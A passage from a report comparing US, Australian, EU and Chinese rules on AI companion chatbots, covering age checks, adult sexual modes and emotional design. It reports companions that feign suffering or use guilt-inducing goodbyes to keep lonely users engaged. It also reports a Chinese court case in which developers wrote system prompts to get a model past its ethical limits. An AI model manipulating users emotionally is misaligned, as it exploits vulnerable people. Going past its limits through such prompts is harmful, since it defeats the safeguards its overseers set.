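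The U.S. attorney general would enforce the age checks and the ban for minors, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue, and state laws that protect users at least as well would remain in effect.

The House has taken a milder approach. It passed a package of children's online safety measures on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The privacy association IAPP says the chatbot provisions echo common state rules, including disclosure, mental health safeguards and breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some covering chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless."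 None of these bills is law.

The FTC is the federal agency best placed to act. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce their age limits. The FTC is using its power to study an industry, and is not accusing the companies of anything or setting rules for them. But the answers could lead to deception cases like the one over *San Andreas*.

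### Australia's codes

Australia has gone further than the US federal government in writing rules that name AI companions. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that took effect on March 9, 2026. The industry drafts such codes, but they bind companies once the Commissioner registers them.

The codes require services to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They also cover chatbots that can hold sexually explicit conversations, even if those chatbots offer only text. A company whose chatbot can produce such material must confirm that a user is an adult before giving access to it. Adults who pass the check may use a mode that produces it. The British government has planned a similar design but has not yet put it into law.

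The Commissioner can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. In October 2025, before the codes applied, she sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. Companies that don't answer a notice risk fines of up to A$825,000 a day. She was collecting information and had not found that anyone had broken the law.

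The codes do less to address emotional attachment. A companion that professes love but avoids explicit content and self-harm falls largely outside the categories of material they restrict. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, doesn't cover private chatbots either, because they aren't social networks.

### Three kinds of European law

The European Union has no single law on permissive modes, but several laws cover different parts of the problem. The Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle what people share, the AI Act governs AI systems, and data protection law governs what companies do with personal information.

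The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of safety. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for pornography. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, while national authorities supervise most of the others. But a service is a platform under the Act only if it spreads its users' material to the public. A chatbot that writes a sex scene for one person in private doesn't obviously do that, so the Act applies most clearly when users publish characters or share what a chatbot made.

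Grok was a clear case because it posted its images on X, which the Commission already supervised as a very large platform. On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including the spread of sexualized images of real people. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. The Digital Services Act would have been much harder to apply if the images had stayed in private chats on Grok's own app.

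The EU's AI Act applies to private conversations. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act doesn't restrict written erotica about invented adults, and its new ban on nudification tools protects the people depicted. Its ban on manipulative techniques, which has applied since February 2025, may matter more for companions. It covers techniques that materially distort a person's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

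A companion that pretends to suffer when a lonely user says goodbye could conceivably violate the first rule. A regulator would have to show both a material effect on the user's decisions and significant harm, and an extra ten minutes of chatting is unlikely to be enough. The rule is better suited to a persona that talks someone out of seeing friends or into spending their savings. It has the advantage of protecting adults, whereas most American rules on manipulation protect only minors. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

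EU member states can be stricter about pornography. France's media regulator can have noncompliant sites blocked, and Germany has long required age-assurance systems that its regulator has approved, according to Tech Policy Press. How these rules apply to a private chatbot is less certain, because legislators wrote them for sites that host content.

In February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to order Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had no working age check, and the regulator considered its replies unsuitable for children and emotionally fragile people. Luka also removed erotic roleplay for adults everywhere, which the order did not require.

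The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them inadequate information about the processing, and had not verified ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had since added an age check, which the authority still considered deficient. The decision left adults free to use a romantic or sexual companion. Data protection law is an indirect way to protect them, though, because a company could fix its privacy notice and age gate while leaving a manipulative character unchanged.

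### China's minor modes and its ban on obscenity

China's companion apps have stronger age gates, at least on paper. Zhan and colleagues found that all six platforms they studied claimed to protect minors, but only the Chinese ones treated this as the company's responsibility. They use real-name verification, which ties an account to a person's official identity, to identify suspected minors and restrict their accounts.

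Maoxiang has the strictest rules. In its mode for minors, users can't create or share anything, comment or spend money, and a minor who has verified their real name can't leave the mode before turning 18. Replika and Nomi state that they are for adults and may delete underage accounts, but their policies describe no way of finding such accounts. As of late 2025, Grok's terms allowed users aged 13 and over and warned of "sexual situations, violence, [and] crude humour", but didn't describe a mode for minors.

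These are written policies, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether the apps follow them. A child who uses a parent's verified account would presumably get past even Maoxiang's lock. Real-name checks also have a serious drawback for adults, since they attach a legal identity to conversations that people may not want even a spouse to read. The anonymous proofs of age that European regulators favor are meant to avoid that connection.

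Chinese adults who pass the check still can't use an adult mode, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid obscene content for users of any age. Selling obscene material is also a crime. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of a companion app called Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. According to the court, they had written system prompts to get the underlying model past its ethical limits. An American company that did this for verified adults would be offering a permissive mode. The developers appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026.

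China also directly regulates emotional design. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that simulates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The draft barred companies from aiming to replace social contact or induce dependence through their designs. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. National rules on such services took effect in July 2026, around the time several companies restricted or withdrew user-created companions.

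The easy-exit requirement is a good model for other countries because it targets the guilt-inducing goodbyes that auditors found in popular companion apps, while still allowing affection and fiction. Regulators that make companies change a companion's behavior should give them enough time to do it gradually, given how users reacted when they lost their companions.

### Whether any of them bans adult opt-in

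Of the four, only China outright bans letting adults opt in to sexual content, though adults there can still choose a romantic companion that stays within the obscenity rules. The United States, Australia and the European Union leave the choice to adults, though a few American states may restrict some features for everyone. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026 and omits bills that have not become law.

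| | Age gate | Sexual features | Emotional design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Required by 25 states for sexual websites, mostly above a one-third threshold; state chatbot laws vary | Legal for adults; many states restrict them for minors | Suicide protocols and AI reminders in many states; limits on manipulation mainly for minors |
| Australia | Required for chatbots that can produce explicit material | Legal for adults after an age check | Few limits beyond material that encourages self-harm |
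| European Union | Recommended for pornography on platforms; some national laws are stricter | Legal for adults; nudification tools banned | Seriously harmful manipulation banned for all ages; AI disclosure required |
| China | Real-name checks and locked minor modes on the apps studied | Obscene content banned for everyone | National rules since July 2026; the draft targeted dependence and difficult exits |
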